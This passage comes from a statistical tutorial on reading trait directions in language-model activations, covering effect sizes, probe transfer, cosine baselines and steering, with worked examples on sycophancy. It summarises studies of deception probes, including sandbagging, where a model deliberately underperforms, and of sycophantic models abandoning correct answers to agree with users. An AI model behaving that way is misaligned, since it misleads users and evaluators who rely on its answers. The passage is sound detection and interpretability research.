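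A low reverse score doesn't refute the claim that a model represents a trait faithfully. In the earlier example, where two other axes had higher variance than the sycophancy axis, a probe was 97.7% accurate, but the label accounted for only 4 of the 55 units of variance. The reverse R² would therefore be 0.07, against a ceiling of 25/55, or 0.45. Behavioural traits are likely to score low for the same reason, because a reply's hidden states also encode its topic, wording and grammar. In the hallucination study, the mean difference separated the groups by 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations but accounted for less than 3% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underrates features with low variance and would also give a low score to a feature that the network encodes faithfully along a curve.

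## Reading a projection histogram and its effect size

Researchers usually present a direction with histograms of the two groups' projections and Cohen's d for the gap between them. However, d can be very large even when the trait makes no difference. Its size then depends on which examples the researchers plotted, what they averaged to get each point, and how many directions they tried.

### From d to overlap

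Let the scores of the examples with the trait have mean m₁, and those without it m₀. Then

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation. Its square is the average of the two groups' variances, weighted by group size.

If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation s, d determines how much the groups overlap. The AUROC is the probability that a random score from group 1 is higher than a random score from group 0. The difference between two such scores has mean m₁ − m₀ and variance 2s², so the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For groups of equal size, the best cut-off is halfway between the means, d/2 standard deviations from each, and its accuracy is Φ(d/2).

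| d | AUROC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 98% |

Even d = 4 can be too low for a monitor if the trait is rare. At d = 4, a cut-off halfway between the two means catches 97.7% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 2.3% of the rest. If one reply in 100 is sycophantic, about 70% of the flagged replies are false alarms.

Psychologists call the AUROC the "common language effect size". *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed data, gives a way to compute it without assuming any shape for the distributions, by counting how often a score from one group exceeds a score from the other. Papers should report this counted value next to d. If it is far from Φ(d/√2), the normal curves assumed in the table don't fit the scores.

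### Why "large" means little

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. According to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Jacob Cohen, who proposed these labels, considered them relative to the research area and method, and thought of a medium effect as one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 as the corresponding values for social psychology.

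Effect-size benchmarks like Cohen's mostly describe measures that researchers fixed in advance, such as a questionnaire score, whereas researchers choose a direction from a space of thousands of dimensions because it separates the groups. Suppose 1,600 coordinates vary independently with equal variance, and each differs between the groups by d = 0.1, half of Cohen's "small". Adding the coordinates multiplies the gap by 1,600 but the standard deviation by only 40, so the sum has a d of 4. This difference is real and would hold up on new examples. But almost any two sets of prompts differ slightly in many ways, so a large d is expected even if the trait has nothing to do with it.

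Large effects are common even when nobody has fitted a direction. The personality-editing study *DPN-LE* asked 1,000 questions with a description of a high-trait personality and again with a low-trait one, then computed d for each neuron from its activations at the last token of the prompt. These neurons are units in the part of each layer that processes every token separately. In layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which has 14,336 of them, the share with an absolute d above 0.8 ranged from 21% for agreeableness to 41% for openness. In layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it ranged from 34% to 50%.

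Sampling noise can't explain these shares, because with 1,000 examples per group it typically produces a d of only about 0.04. But the prompts in the two groups contain different personality descriptions, so a neuron that responds to the words of the description can pass the cut-off. Up to half of a layer's neurons pass, so the cut-off alone is also a poor way to find neurons specific to personality. *DPN-LE* narrows the selection to about 70 neurons per layer in the Llama model by also requiring the raw difference in means to be among the largest 0.5%. The d cut-off adds little to this second requirement, since even in the noisiest cases it removed only 1–4% of the neurons that met it. For Qwen, the study lowered the d cut-off to 0.3 on the grounds that the model's activation differences were weaker, but at the layers listed in its tables, Qwen has a larger share of neurons above 0.8 than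 Llama.

### Plotting the examples that defined the direction

Effect sizes can be far larger when the histogram shows the same examples that the researcher used to compute the direction. Held-out data avoids this inflation, as it does for probes. Knowing the size of the inflation helps readers judge how much to discount a histogram when a paper doesn't specify which examples it plotted.

A short calculation, which does not come from a published study, gives the size. Suppose there are n examples in each group and D independent coordinates, each with variance σ², and the trait makes no difference to any of them. The group averages still differ by chance. In each coordinate this difference has variance 2σ²/n, so the squared length of the mean difference is about 2Dσ²/n. Projecting the examples onto the mean-difference direction puts the group means exactly that vector's length apart, which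 is σ√(2D/n). The standard deviation within each group stays close to σ, because for normal data the averages are independent of how the examples vary around them. Dividing the gap by the spread gives

d ≈ √(2D/n)

With 4,096 coordinates and 100 examples per group, d is about 9 on the examples used to find the direction, even though the groups don't differ. *Not normal* notes that values of d beyond 3 are rare in practice. On new examples, d along the same direction would be about 0.

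A real difference would barely change such a plot. If the groups truly differed by d = 2 along some direction, the measured effect size would be √(2² + 2D/n) on the original examples, or 9.3 instead of 9.0. It would be only 2²/9.3 = 0.43 on new examples, because chance differences make up most of the computed direction. With 10,000 examples per group, it would be 2.2 on the original examples and 1.8 on new ones.

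Statisticians met this problem in genetics, where studies often measure thousands of genes in a few dozen people. In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013), Wei, Lee and colleagues drew two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution and fitted a direction to separate them. The projections formed two clearly separated groups, and did so again when the researchers shuffled the labels and refitted the direction. More generally, according to *High dimensionality* (2019), once there are nearly as many dimensions as data points, almost any pattern will appear in some projection, including an outlier or two clean groups, whatever the data are like.

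#### When some directions vary more than others

Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which reduces the inflation. If Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, D in the formula gives way to the participation ratio

(tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The ratio is D if every direction has the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. To see where it comes from, note that the squared length of the mean difference is now about 2 tr Σ/n. Chance differences fall mostly along the most variable directions, so the variance of the scores is about tr(Σ²)/tr Σ. Dividing the first by the second gives d² ≈ (2/n) × the participation ratio. A ratio of 50 with 100 examples per group still gives d = 1, which is "large" by Cohen's labels.

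Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured this ratio in six models on text from Wikipedia. At the final layer it was 1.2 in GPT-2 medium, 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 113 in Pythia-70m. With 100 examples per group, chance alone would give a d of about 0.15, 0.6 and 1.5 respectively. In the middle layer of all three Qwen models the ratio was below 1.1, because one direction carried nearly all the variance. A plain mean difference is therefore unlikely to give a d near 9 by chance. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance or applying the covariance correction in a discriminant usually makes the variances more even, and either can bring back much of the inflation.

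The formula fits the study of capitulation described earlier surprisingly well. At the selected layer, the study's pilot direction had an AUROC of 0.79 on the 52 exchanges that defined it, which corresponds to d = 1.14. Assuming two equal groups of 26, a participation ratio of 17 would produce this value without any capitulation signal. The same ratio predicts an AUROC of 0.62 for 355 exchanges, which matches the researchers' result.

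#### Choosing a baseline for d

Comparing a probe with random directions can't reveal this kind of inflation. A random direction isn't fitted to the labels, so its AUROC would be near 0.5 even if the probe's separation were entirely an artefact. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction would typically have a d of about 0.1, compared with 9 for the mean difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports AUROCs close to 0.5 for random directions at every layer of six models, and takes the gap between these and its probe's scores as confirmation that the probe's direction is genuine. Its test examples were new, so its scores aren't inflated in this way, but the gap wouldn't have revealed the inflation if they were.

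The shuffled-label test is a fairer baseline, but d can look unusually large against it even when the two groups have the same mean. Wei and colleagues compared two samples with equal means but different spreads. The raw gap between the projected group means was similar to the gaps from shuffled labels. The t-statistic, which is d multiplied by a constant when the groups are of equal size, was among the largest when compared with the values from shuffled labels.

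This happens because each example shifts its own group's average towards itself, and examples from the more variable group shift it further. With the true labels, members of a group shift the average by about the same amount, so their scores stay close together. Shuffling mixes examples that cause large and small shifts in the same group, which spreads out the scores and lowers d. A d higher than in every shuffled run may therefore reflect only a difference in spread, so the raw gap is worth testing too.

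### Averaging, and picking the best

Averaging tightens the groups in a histogram, as it does in a principal-component plot. If each point is the average of k independent replies, d grows by a factor of √k. A trait that separates single replies by d = 0.2, with an AUROC of 0.56, therefore separates averages of 100 replies by d = 2.

Replies to the same prompt, or in the same role, are rarely independent. If any two replies in an average have a correlation of ρ, d grows by

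√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

which can never exceed 1/√ρ. With ρ = 0.1, averaging multiplies d by at most 3.2, however many replies there are. The same formula applies to averaging over the tokens of a reply, which are usually strongly correlated.

Picking the direction with the largest d from many candidates also inflates the effect size. With 100 examples per group and no real effect, the d of any fixed direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(2/100) = 0.14. The largest of 150 such values, ignoring sign, is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from zero, or 0.4. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) picks a direction for output language this way from the top 150 principal components, but uses at least 10,000 sentence pairs, so chance would produce a maximum of only about 0.04.

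Picking the best layer has a similar effect, but it doesn't always undermine the conclusion. Noël reanalysed a study of 15 models in which larger models scored higher on awareness of being evaluated (r = 0.600), measured by the score at each model's best layer. Choosing the best layer accounted for about 30% of the typical score. Subtracting this contribution lowered the correlation only to 0.561, because the contribution was roughly the same for small and large models. Claims about which layer is best are less reliable. For the models in another study, resampling the test prompts moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst.

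### What the shape adds

Very different histograms can have the same d, because d depends only on the means and the spreads. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which examines 36 behaviours in Llama 2, uses a scale on which the two group means are always at −1 and 1, so that the width and shape of the groups are easier to compare across behaviours.

Two peaks in a histogram don't establish that a model represents a trait as all-or-nothing. Plotting each group as its own curve produces two peaks however much the groups overlap. When the groups are pooled into one histogram, two peaks appear only if d is above 2, assuming both groups are normal with equal size and spread. Even then, the gap between the peaks may come from how the researcher collected the examples. Prompts that ask for either extreme flattery or extreme bluntness leave out everything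 in between, so the histogram can't show whether the model represents flattery as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree. Adding the scores of ordinary replies to the plot would help show which.

A long tail may mean the direction detects something present in only some of the examples. Suppose candid replies have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and four-fifths of the sycophantic replies have the same distribution, while the rest are centred on 5. Then d is 0.58, the same as if the whole sycophantic group had the candid distribution shifted up by 0.58. But a monitor that flags scores above 3 would catch about 20% of the sycophantic replies in the first case and 0.8% in the second. The tail might consist of the only replies that really were sycophantic, or of those that contain a phrase such as "Great point".

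A tail in the histogram might come from only a few prompts. If the data consist of 50 replies to each of 20 questions, every reply in the tail could answer one of four questions about poetry. The pooled histogram would look the same if the tail came from all 20 questions, so researchers should also plot the gap between the two groups for each question separately. If Cohen's d drops sharply when they leave out a few questions, it is weak evidence about the trait in general.

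When the groups have unequal spreads, d also depends on how many examples each group has. Suppose the means are 2 apart and the standard deviations are 3 for sycophantic replies and 1 for candid ones. With equal numbers, d is 0.89. With 100 sycophantic replies and 900 candid ones, it is 1.49, although neither distribution has changed. A difference in spread can also help distinguish the groups in a way that d does not measure. If the two means were equal, d would be 0 and the AUROC 0.5, but a rule that labelled scores at both extremes as sycophantic would be right 74% of the time. No single cut-off on this score could do as well, so this result would count against the claim that the trait is separable along that direction.

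### Word pairs against random pairs

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used translated word pairs to find directions for 28 language contrasts, such as English to French, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, they subtracted one word's output vector from the other's, then averaged these differences to get the direction. To avoid in-sample inflation, they projected each difference onto a direction computed from all the other pairs. They compared the results with those for differences between random words.

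The random differences were centred near zero, while the translated pairs lay further to the right, with a long right tail. The separation was clean for a non-linguistic contrast (male to female), partial for most language pairs, and weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Marinov and colleagues did not report d, which would have summarised such skewed distributions poorly.

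Random words are a weak baseline, however, because the differences between them have no consistent direction. Any regular difference between French and English words, including spelling conventions, would therefore move the translated pairs to the right. Marinov and colleagues found that directions involving German overlapped with one for capitalisation, which they attribute to German's capitalised nouns.

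Their second set of histograms is a better test of what the directions track. It shows projections of the models' representations of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages. Directions involving French or Spanish separated the two sets of passages clearly, and the male-to-female direction left them largely overlapping. But the Italian-to-Portuguese direction also separated them somewhat, although neither language was in the data. Someone who had plotted only that direction could have mistaken a difference between French and Spanish for one between Italian and Portuguese. Plotting the same examples along directions for related traits takes little extra work and can catch this kind of mistake.

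### Effect size and control

Marinov and colleagues also added the language directions to the models' representations. This shifted the odds of the target words in the expected direction, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. No one could have predicted this from their histograms, because d depends only on the hidden states at one layer and their labels. Replacing all the later layers would leave the hidden states at the measured layer, and therefore d, unchanged for the same text, but moving those hidden states along the direction could then have a completely different effect.

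The natural spread of hidden states along a direction doesn't predict this effect either. Quemy added vectors of equal length to the final hidden states of GPT-2 small. Vectors along the eight directions with the most variance changed the predicted next-token probabilities less than random vectors did. Vectors along eight directions chosen for their influence on the output changed the probabilities about 50 times as much as the high-variance vectors did.

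*DPN-LE* includes a small test of whether d helps to choose what to change. It compares pushing all the selected neurons equally with pushing those with a higher d harder, using weights from 0.75 to 1. At the same nominal strength, the weighted version had a lower average trait score than the unweighted one (8.33 versus 8.59 out of 10) but higher fluency (9.63 versus 9.33). The unweighted results at other strengths suggest that pushing every neuron about 12% less would have had nearly the same effect, so weighting by d seems to have added little.

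Separation can still help predict which directions will steer a model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, computed mean differences for 38 multiple-choice datasets in six models. They measured separation as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the sum of the two groups' total variances. When there is no real difference between the groups, this ratio is about 1/n regardless of the number of dimensions, so it is much less prone to inflation than d. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly adding the mean-difference vector shifted the models towards the trait's answers on held-out questions.

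The correlation of 0.76 between separation and steerability is a good reason to try well-separated directions first, but it leaves about 42% of the variance in steering unexplained. Bhattarai and Alhanai also caution that a third factor may cause both. They had to steer the models with every vector to find this relationship, because d and similar measures are computed from unmodified hidden states.

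## Testing whether one direction covers the whole trait

A sycophantic model might agree with a false claim, drop a correct answer after an objection, endorse an opinion it first declined to endorse, or call a simple question brilliant. A direction found from examples of one of these behaviours might not detect or change the others. Researchers can test this by comparing the directions for different behaviours, training a probe on one behaviour and trying it on another, or steering along one direction and measuring all the behaviours.

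### What counts as a high cosine

Two random directions in a space of D dimensions have a cosine of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. If the first axis is drawn along the first direction, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction, scaled to unit length. The squares of that direction's D coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/D, which is the variance of the cosine. At D = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this baseline and counts a cosine of 0.05 as clearly above chance.

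This baseline is too low for hidden states, which vary much more along some directions than others. For UniAR, a model that handles text and images, the formula also gives 0.016, but *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.75 between random pairs of activations from the middle layers. Part of this similarity comes from a mean that all the activations share, which cancels out in a mean difference.

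Uneven variance still affects mean differences, because chance differences between groups fall mostly along the most variable directions. Two unrelated mean differences therefore tend to lie near the same few axes, and the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly 1/√(participation ratio) rather than 1/√D. Quemy's ratio of 19 for the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B gives a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a cosine of 0.3 there could easily be noise.

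Measuring the baseline is safer than calculating it. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) compares real data with random data that has the same mean and covariance. For trait directions, researchers can shuffle the labels in each dataset, recompute the directions and measure the cosines between them. They should also compare directions from two halves of the same dataset, because sampling noise keeps even their cosine below 1.

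When two directions share a comparison group, their cosine similarity should be judged against a much higher baseline. Suppose the average hidden states of agreeing, praising and candid replies are the corners of an equilateral triangle. The directions from candid to agreeing and from candid to praising are then 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, even though agreement is no closer to praise than to candour.

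A low cosine can mislead too, because probes with very different weights can still give similar scores. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83, because the weights differ only on the coordinate that hardly varies.

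Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend using this correlation in place of the ordinary cosine:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here u is the probe from the original dataset, v is a probe trained on the new dataset, and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the new dataset. Across three models and 24 datasets, this measure predicted the AUROC of the transferred probe with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, while the R² of the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. When v was a mean difference instead of a trained probe, the measure's R² fell to 0.79. The measure requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which could be used to test the probe directly, so it is more useful for explaining why a probe transferred than for predicting whether it will.

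### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours: repeating a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), repeating a true one (genuine agreement), and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual claims, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the prompt didn't include a user's claim. The direction for each behaviour was the difference between the mean activation for replies that showed it and the mean for all other replies.

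In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2–10. It fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered. In layers 20–30, these directions distinguished the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the three behaviours separately.

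For the two kinds of agreement, there is a simpler explanation. Suppose the hidden state contains a vector *a* whenever the reply agrees with the user, and a perpendicular vector *c* whenever the user's claim is true. Sycophantic agreement then averages *a*, genuine agreement *a* + *c*, correct disagreement 0 and incorrect disagreement *c*. With equal numbers of each, subtracting the average of the other three gives ⅔(*a* − *c*) for sycophantic agreement and ⅔(*a* + *c*) for genuine agreement. The cosine between these two directions is

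(|a|² − |c|²) / (|a|² + |c|²)

This is close to 1 in early layers if *c* is still short, and falls to 0 once *c* is as long as *a*. So a single agreement signal plus a separate signal for whether the claim is true would produce the reported drop from 0.99 to 0.07.

The steering results look more decisive. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3-30B along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the other behaviours by at most 1.0. The corresponding figures were 8.7 and 0.4 for genuine agreement, and 9.3 and 0.4 for praise. Praise was less clearly separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed it by 38.8 points with a side effect of 7.9 points on the other behaviours.

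However, the experiment could hardly detect whether steering one kind of agreement also affected the other. Because of the question filter, the unsteered model already agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic-agreement direction and subtracted the genuine-agreement one. Adding a direction for agreement in general would also have raised sycophantic agreement while leaving genuine agreement at its maximum, and subtracting it would have lowered genuine agreement while leaving sycophantic agreement near zero.

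The test on 2,451 harder questions is more informative because both behaviours had room to increase. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction raised these figures to 52.7% and 6.3%, and adding the genuine-agreement direction raised them to 50.7% and 9.1%. Each direction mostly affected its own behaviour, which a single agreement direction can't explain. However, the effects are small and come from one layer of one model.

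It is easier to believe that praise is separate from agreement, since praise can accompany any answer. But the researchers measured praise by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective, which is much narrower than flattery in ordinary conversation.

### Checking the other side of each claim

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows what a steering test can miss if it includes only false claims. Buchan asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it agreed with each of two opposing positions on 25 topics. The steering vector ran from the model's mean activation just before agreeing replies to its mean activation just before disagreeing ones.

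On topics where the model had endorsed both sides, mostly matters of taste such as cats or dogs, steering cut agreement from 93% to about 10%. It also reduced agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% to 20%, depending on the analysis. Before steering, the model agreed with fewer than 6% of the contrary falsehoods, so testing only those would not have revealed this harm. In prompts without the original "friend having a casual conversation" framing, agreement with the facts fell from 100% to 70%, even at half the steering strength.

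Buchan also compared the main directions of variation within the two kinds of agreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity was 0.153, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the agreeing examples, but the steering vector projected almost equally onto both. The lower similarity might reflect the subject rather than the kind of agreement, because the sycophantic examples were mostly about tastes and the others about facts.

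### Factual and opinion sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* tested whether probes transfer between two forms of sycophancy. In the factual form, the model corrects a false claim, the user objects, and the model then accepts the claim. In the opinion form, the model abandons a neutral position to endorse the user's view. For each form and model, the study used 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations and read the hidden state at the end of the final reply.

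Comparing probes on the same test examples is the fairest way to measure transfer, since one dataset may be harder than the other. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and test examples | Trained on the same form | Trained on the other form | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
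| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The steering results were similar. In Gemma, the two steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each shifted both forms of sycophancy by 64 to 82 percentage points over the range of strengths tested. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11. Factual sycophancy shifted by 22 points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector, while opinion sycophancy shifted by 59 points with the opinion vector and 19 with the factual vector. Using two separate vectors in Llama instead of a combined one reduced the lowest rate achieved without making too many replies unclassifiable from 11% to 9% for factual sycophancy and from 14% to 7% for opinion sycophancy.

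The study concludes that Gemma represents the two forms similarly and Llama represents them more distinctly. The agreement between probing and steering makes this plausible, but shared wording could explain part of the result. In the published examples, Gemma gives in on facts with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and on opinions with "You're right to push back." A probe that detected these phrases would transfer well between the two forms. Within each form, the earlier word-count baselines performed nearly as well as the probes, especially in Gemma. Training such a baseline on one form and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer comes from shared phrases.

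A probe's ability to distinguish the two forms is weak evidence of whether they share a direction. In both models, probes distinguished factual from opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 1.00, even in Gemma, where the sycophancy probes transferred well. This is unsurprising because the two datasets had different subject matter.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, make a stronger claim on similar evidence. In 948 situations, they used system prompts to make a Gemma 2 model agree out of warmth, a desire for approval or fear of conflict. From layer 14, probes identified the motive perfectly. These probes may have detected only differences between the prompts, but probes also reached 96.7% accuracy when only the situation suggested the motive. Probes trained in one setting did poorly in the other until the researchers removed a constant offset, which raised accuracy to 81.7%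 at layer 22. Such an offset moves all the examples past the probe's cut-off without changing how they differ from each other, so researchers should check for one before concluding that the directions differ.

### Different directions with the same effect

Steering along two clearly different directions may have much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusing harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. But steering towards refusal along any of them produced a similar trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.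 The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a reminder that the model isn't human.

Most of these directions were computed using the same harmless prompts for comparison, so cosines near 0.5 could come from the triangle effect described above and aren't enough to show that the kinds of refusal have a common core. Joad and colleagues have better evidence for one. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some components common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a style or subject. A common core would explain the steering results, because a strong enough push along any of the directions would activate it. The main comparison somewhat exaggerates how similar the steering effects are, since in most cases the models were steered strongly enough to refuse nearly everything.

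Aamir and Bin Adil cite a study with a similar result for sycophancy. Steering towards doubtful or scrutinising personas achieved 68–98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a dedicated sycophancy vector did, although the persona and sycophancy directions were largely independent. A low cosine between two directions is therefore a reason to test whether their effects differ, but isn't enough to show that they do.

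### Why a probe fails to transfer

If a sycophancy probe fails on a second dataset, the model may represent the kinds of sycophancy in the two datasets differently, or the probe may have learned cues specific to the first dataset, such as the format differences discussed earlier.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, favour the second explanation for deception. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.87 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.71 on another and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They then searched the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data for a small set that transferred better. The AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset with about 15 components, and to about 0.83 on sandbagging with 14. The probe's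 weights still came only from the role-playing data.

This search used labels from the new datasets to choose the components, so it is weaker evidence of a shared deception signal than it seems. Even if role-playing and sandbagging had nothing in common, about half of the 100 components would have weights of the right sign by chance, and the search could pick the most useful of those. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would show how well it can do by chance.

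Yoo and Skapars also ran a version that avoids the problem. A language model read the examples at both ends of each component and rated how well the contrast between them would generalise, without seeing the new datasets. Keeping only the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. Dataset-specific cues therefore seem to explain much of the failure on insider trading, but most of the failure on sandbagging remains unexplained.

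#### Probing in persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to remove such cues by building the coordinates from separate data. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as 8 deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and 7 honest ones, such as a fact-checker. For sycophancy, they used 5 personas of each kind. They averaged the layer-14 hidden states for each persona and ran PCA on the averages. Using only the first three components, they trained and tested probes on every pairing of five deception datasets, and did the same with five sycophancy datasets.

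The persona coordinates improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had done worst. A combined set of coordinates also helped many probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. But some probes did worse on the dataset they were trained on, and transfer also declined in some cases where it had already worked well. Three coordinates evidently leave out information that is useful within a dataset. The results for Llama 3-8B were broadly similar.

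Individual results are noisy, especially for sycophancy, where the test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. With 20 examples in each group, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08. Using three coordinates instead of thousands reduces overfitting regardless of what the coordinates represent, so the important comparisons are with random subspaces and with components from the datasets themselves. Mahadik and Skapars ran both comparisons. Because the test sets are so small, only a pattern across many pairs is convincing.

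The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. The clusters might reflect two kinds of sycophancy, but a common source could also produce a cluster, and three of the five datasets come from a single benchmark, ELEPHANT. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are real or come from their method.

#### Training on everything at once

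A single direction may work on two datasets even if a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes transferred well between the five kinds but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single dataset can fail to find it.

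A direction that detects several kinds of sycophancy could be the sum of unrelated directions. Suppose one kind of sycophancy raises the first coordinate of the activations by 3 and another raises the second by 3, and that the coordinates are independent with a standard deviation of 1. A probe for either kind has an AUROC of 0.98 on that kind and 0.5 on the other. The sum of the coordinates scores 0.93 on both, although the two kinds have nothing in common. The "trained on both" probe in Llama, which reached 0.92 on factual and opinion sycophancy, is therefore enough for a monitor but doesn't show that Llama has a single sycophancy variable.

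Ying and colleagues consider this possibility themselves, partly because of a steering test on factual questions in an 8-billion-parameter model. Steering with directions specific to one dataset slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers on average, while steering with the general direction slightly worsened it.

Some evidence suggests that transfer depends on the model as well as the data. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. If the base and chat versions were tested on comparable replies, dataset cues alone can't explain this drop. Assistant training may have made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

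#### Telling the two explanations apart

Poor transfer between one factual dataset and one opinion dataset is weak evidence that a trait is really several things. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37 across different wordings, although all were supposed to measure the same property. Differences in wording between the two datasets could easily have as large an effect.

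A better experiment would use several independently written datasets for each kind of sycophancy. If probes transfer between the factual datasets and between the opinion datasets, but not from one group to the other, the distinction is probably real. If probes also fail to transfer within each group, they are probably learning cues specific to each dataset. The factual-and-opinion study had only one dataset for each form, and the nine main datasets in the agreement-and-praise study followed similar templates, so neither study can make this comparison. Until a study does, a paper that finds a direction from factual pushback should call it a direction for giving in on facts rather than "the sycophancy direction".

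## Testing control by changing the activations

Researchers test whether a direction controls a trait by steering along it or ablating it, then reading what the model writes. Arditi and colleagues made these two interventions standard in 2024, when they reported that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction.

### Two ways to change a hidden state

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the hidden state h:

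h ← h + αv

The number α is the dose, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation instead subtracts whatever projection the hidden state already has:

h ← h − (h · v)v

In the toy example from the start, v was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the first sycophantic reply, (3, 2, 5), had a projection of 3.4. Steering with α = −4 moves the reply to (0.6, −1.2, 5) and its projection to −0.6. Ablation moves the reply to (0.96, −0.72, 5) and its projection to zero. Steering moves every hidden state by the same amount, so the differences between them remain, while ablation sets all their projections to zero.

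Plain ablation treats zero as neutral, which can be badly wrong. If sycophantic replies average 52 along a direction and candid ones 48, setting every score to zero pushes the average reply towards the candid side by more than 12 times the gap between the groups. Any change in behaviour might then come from the size of the push. The usual repair is to move each score to the average instead:

h ← h − ((h − μ) · v)v

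Here μ is the average hidden state over a reference set. The four replies in the toy example have an average score of 0.3, so this version gives every reply a score of 0.3. A reference set with equal numbers of sycophantic and candid replies puts every hidden state halfway between the two groups, while one with only candid replies makes them all look candid.

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and ablation tests whether it is necessary (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, 2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the narrower claim that steering suggests sufficiency in a particular context and ablation suggests necessity on a particular distribution of inputs. Successful steering is therefore evidence that the direction can be used to control the behaviour, while successful ablation is evidence that the model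 uses the direction.

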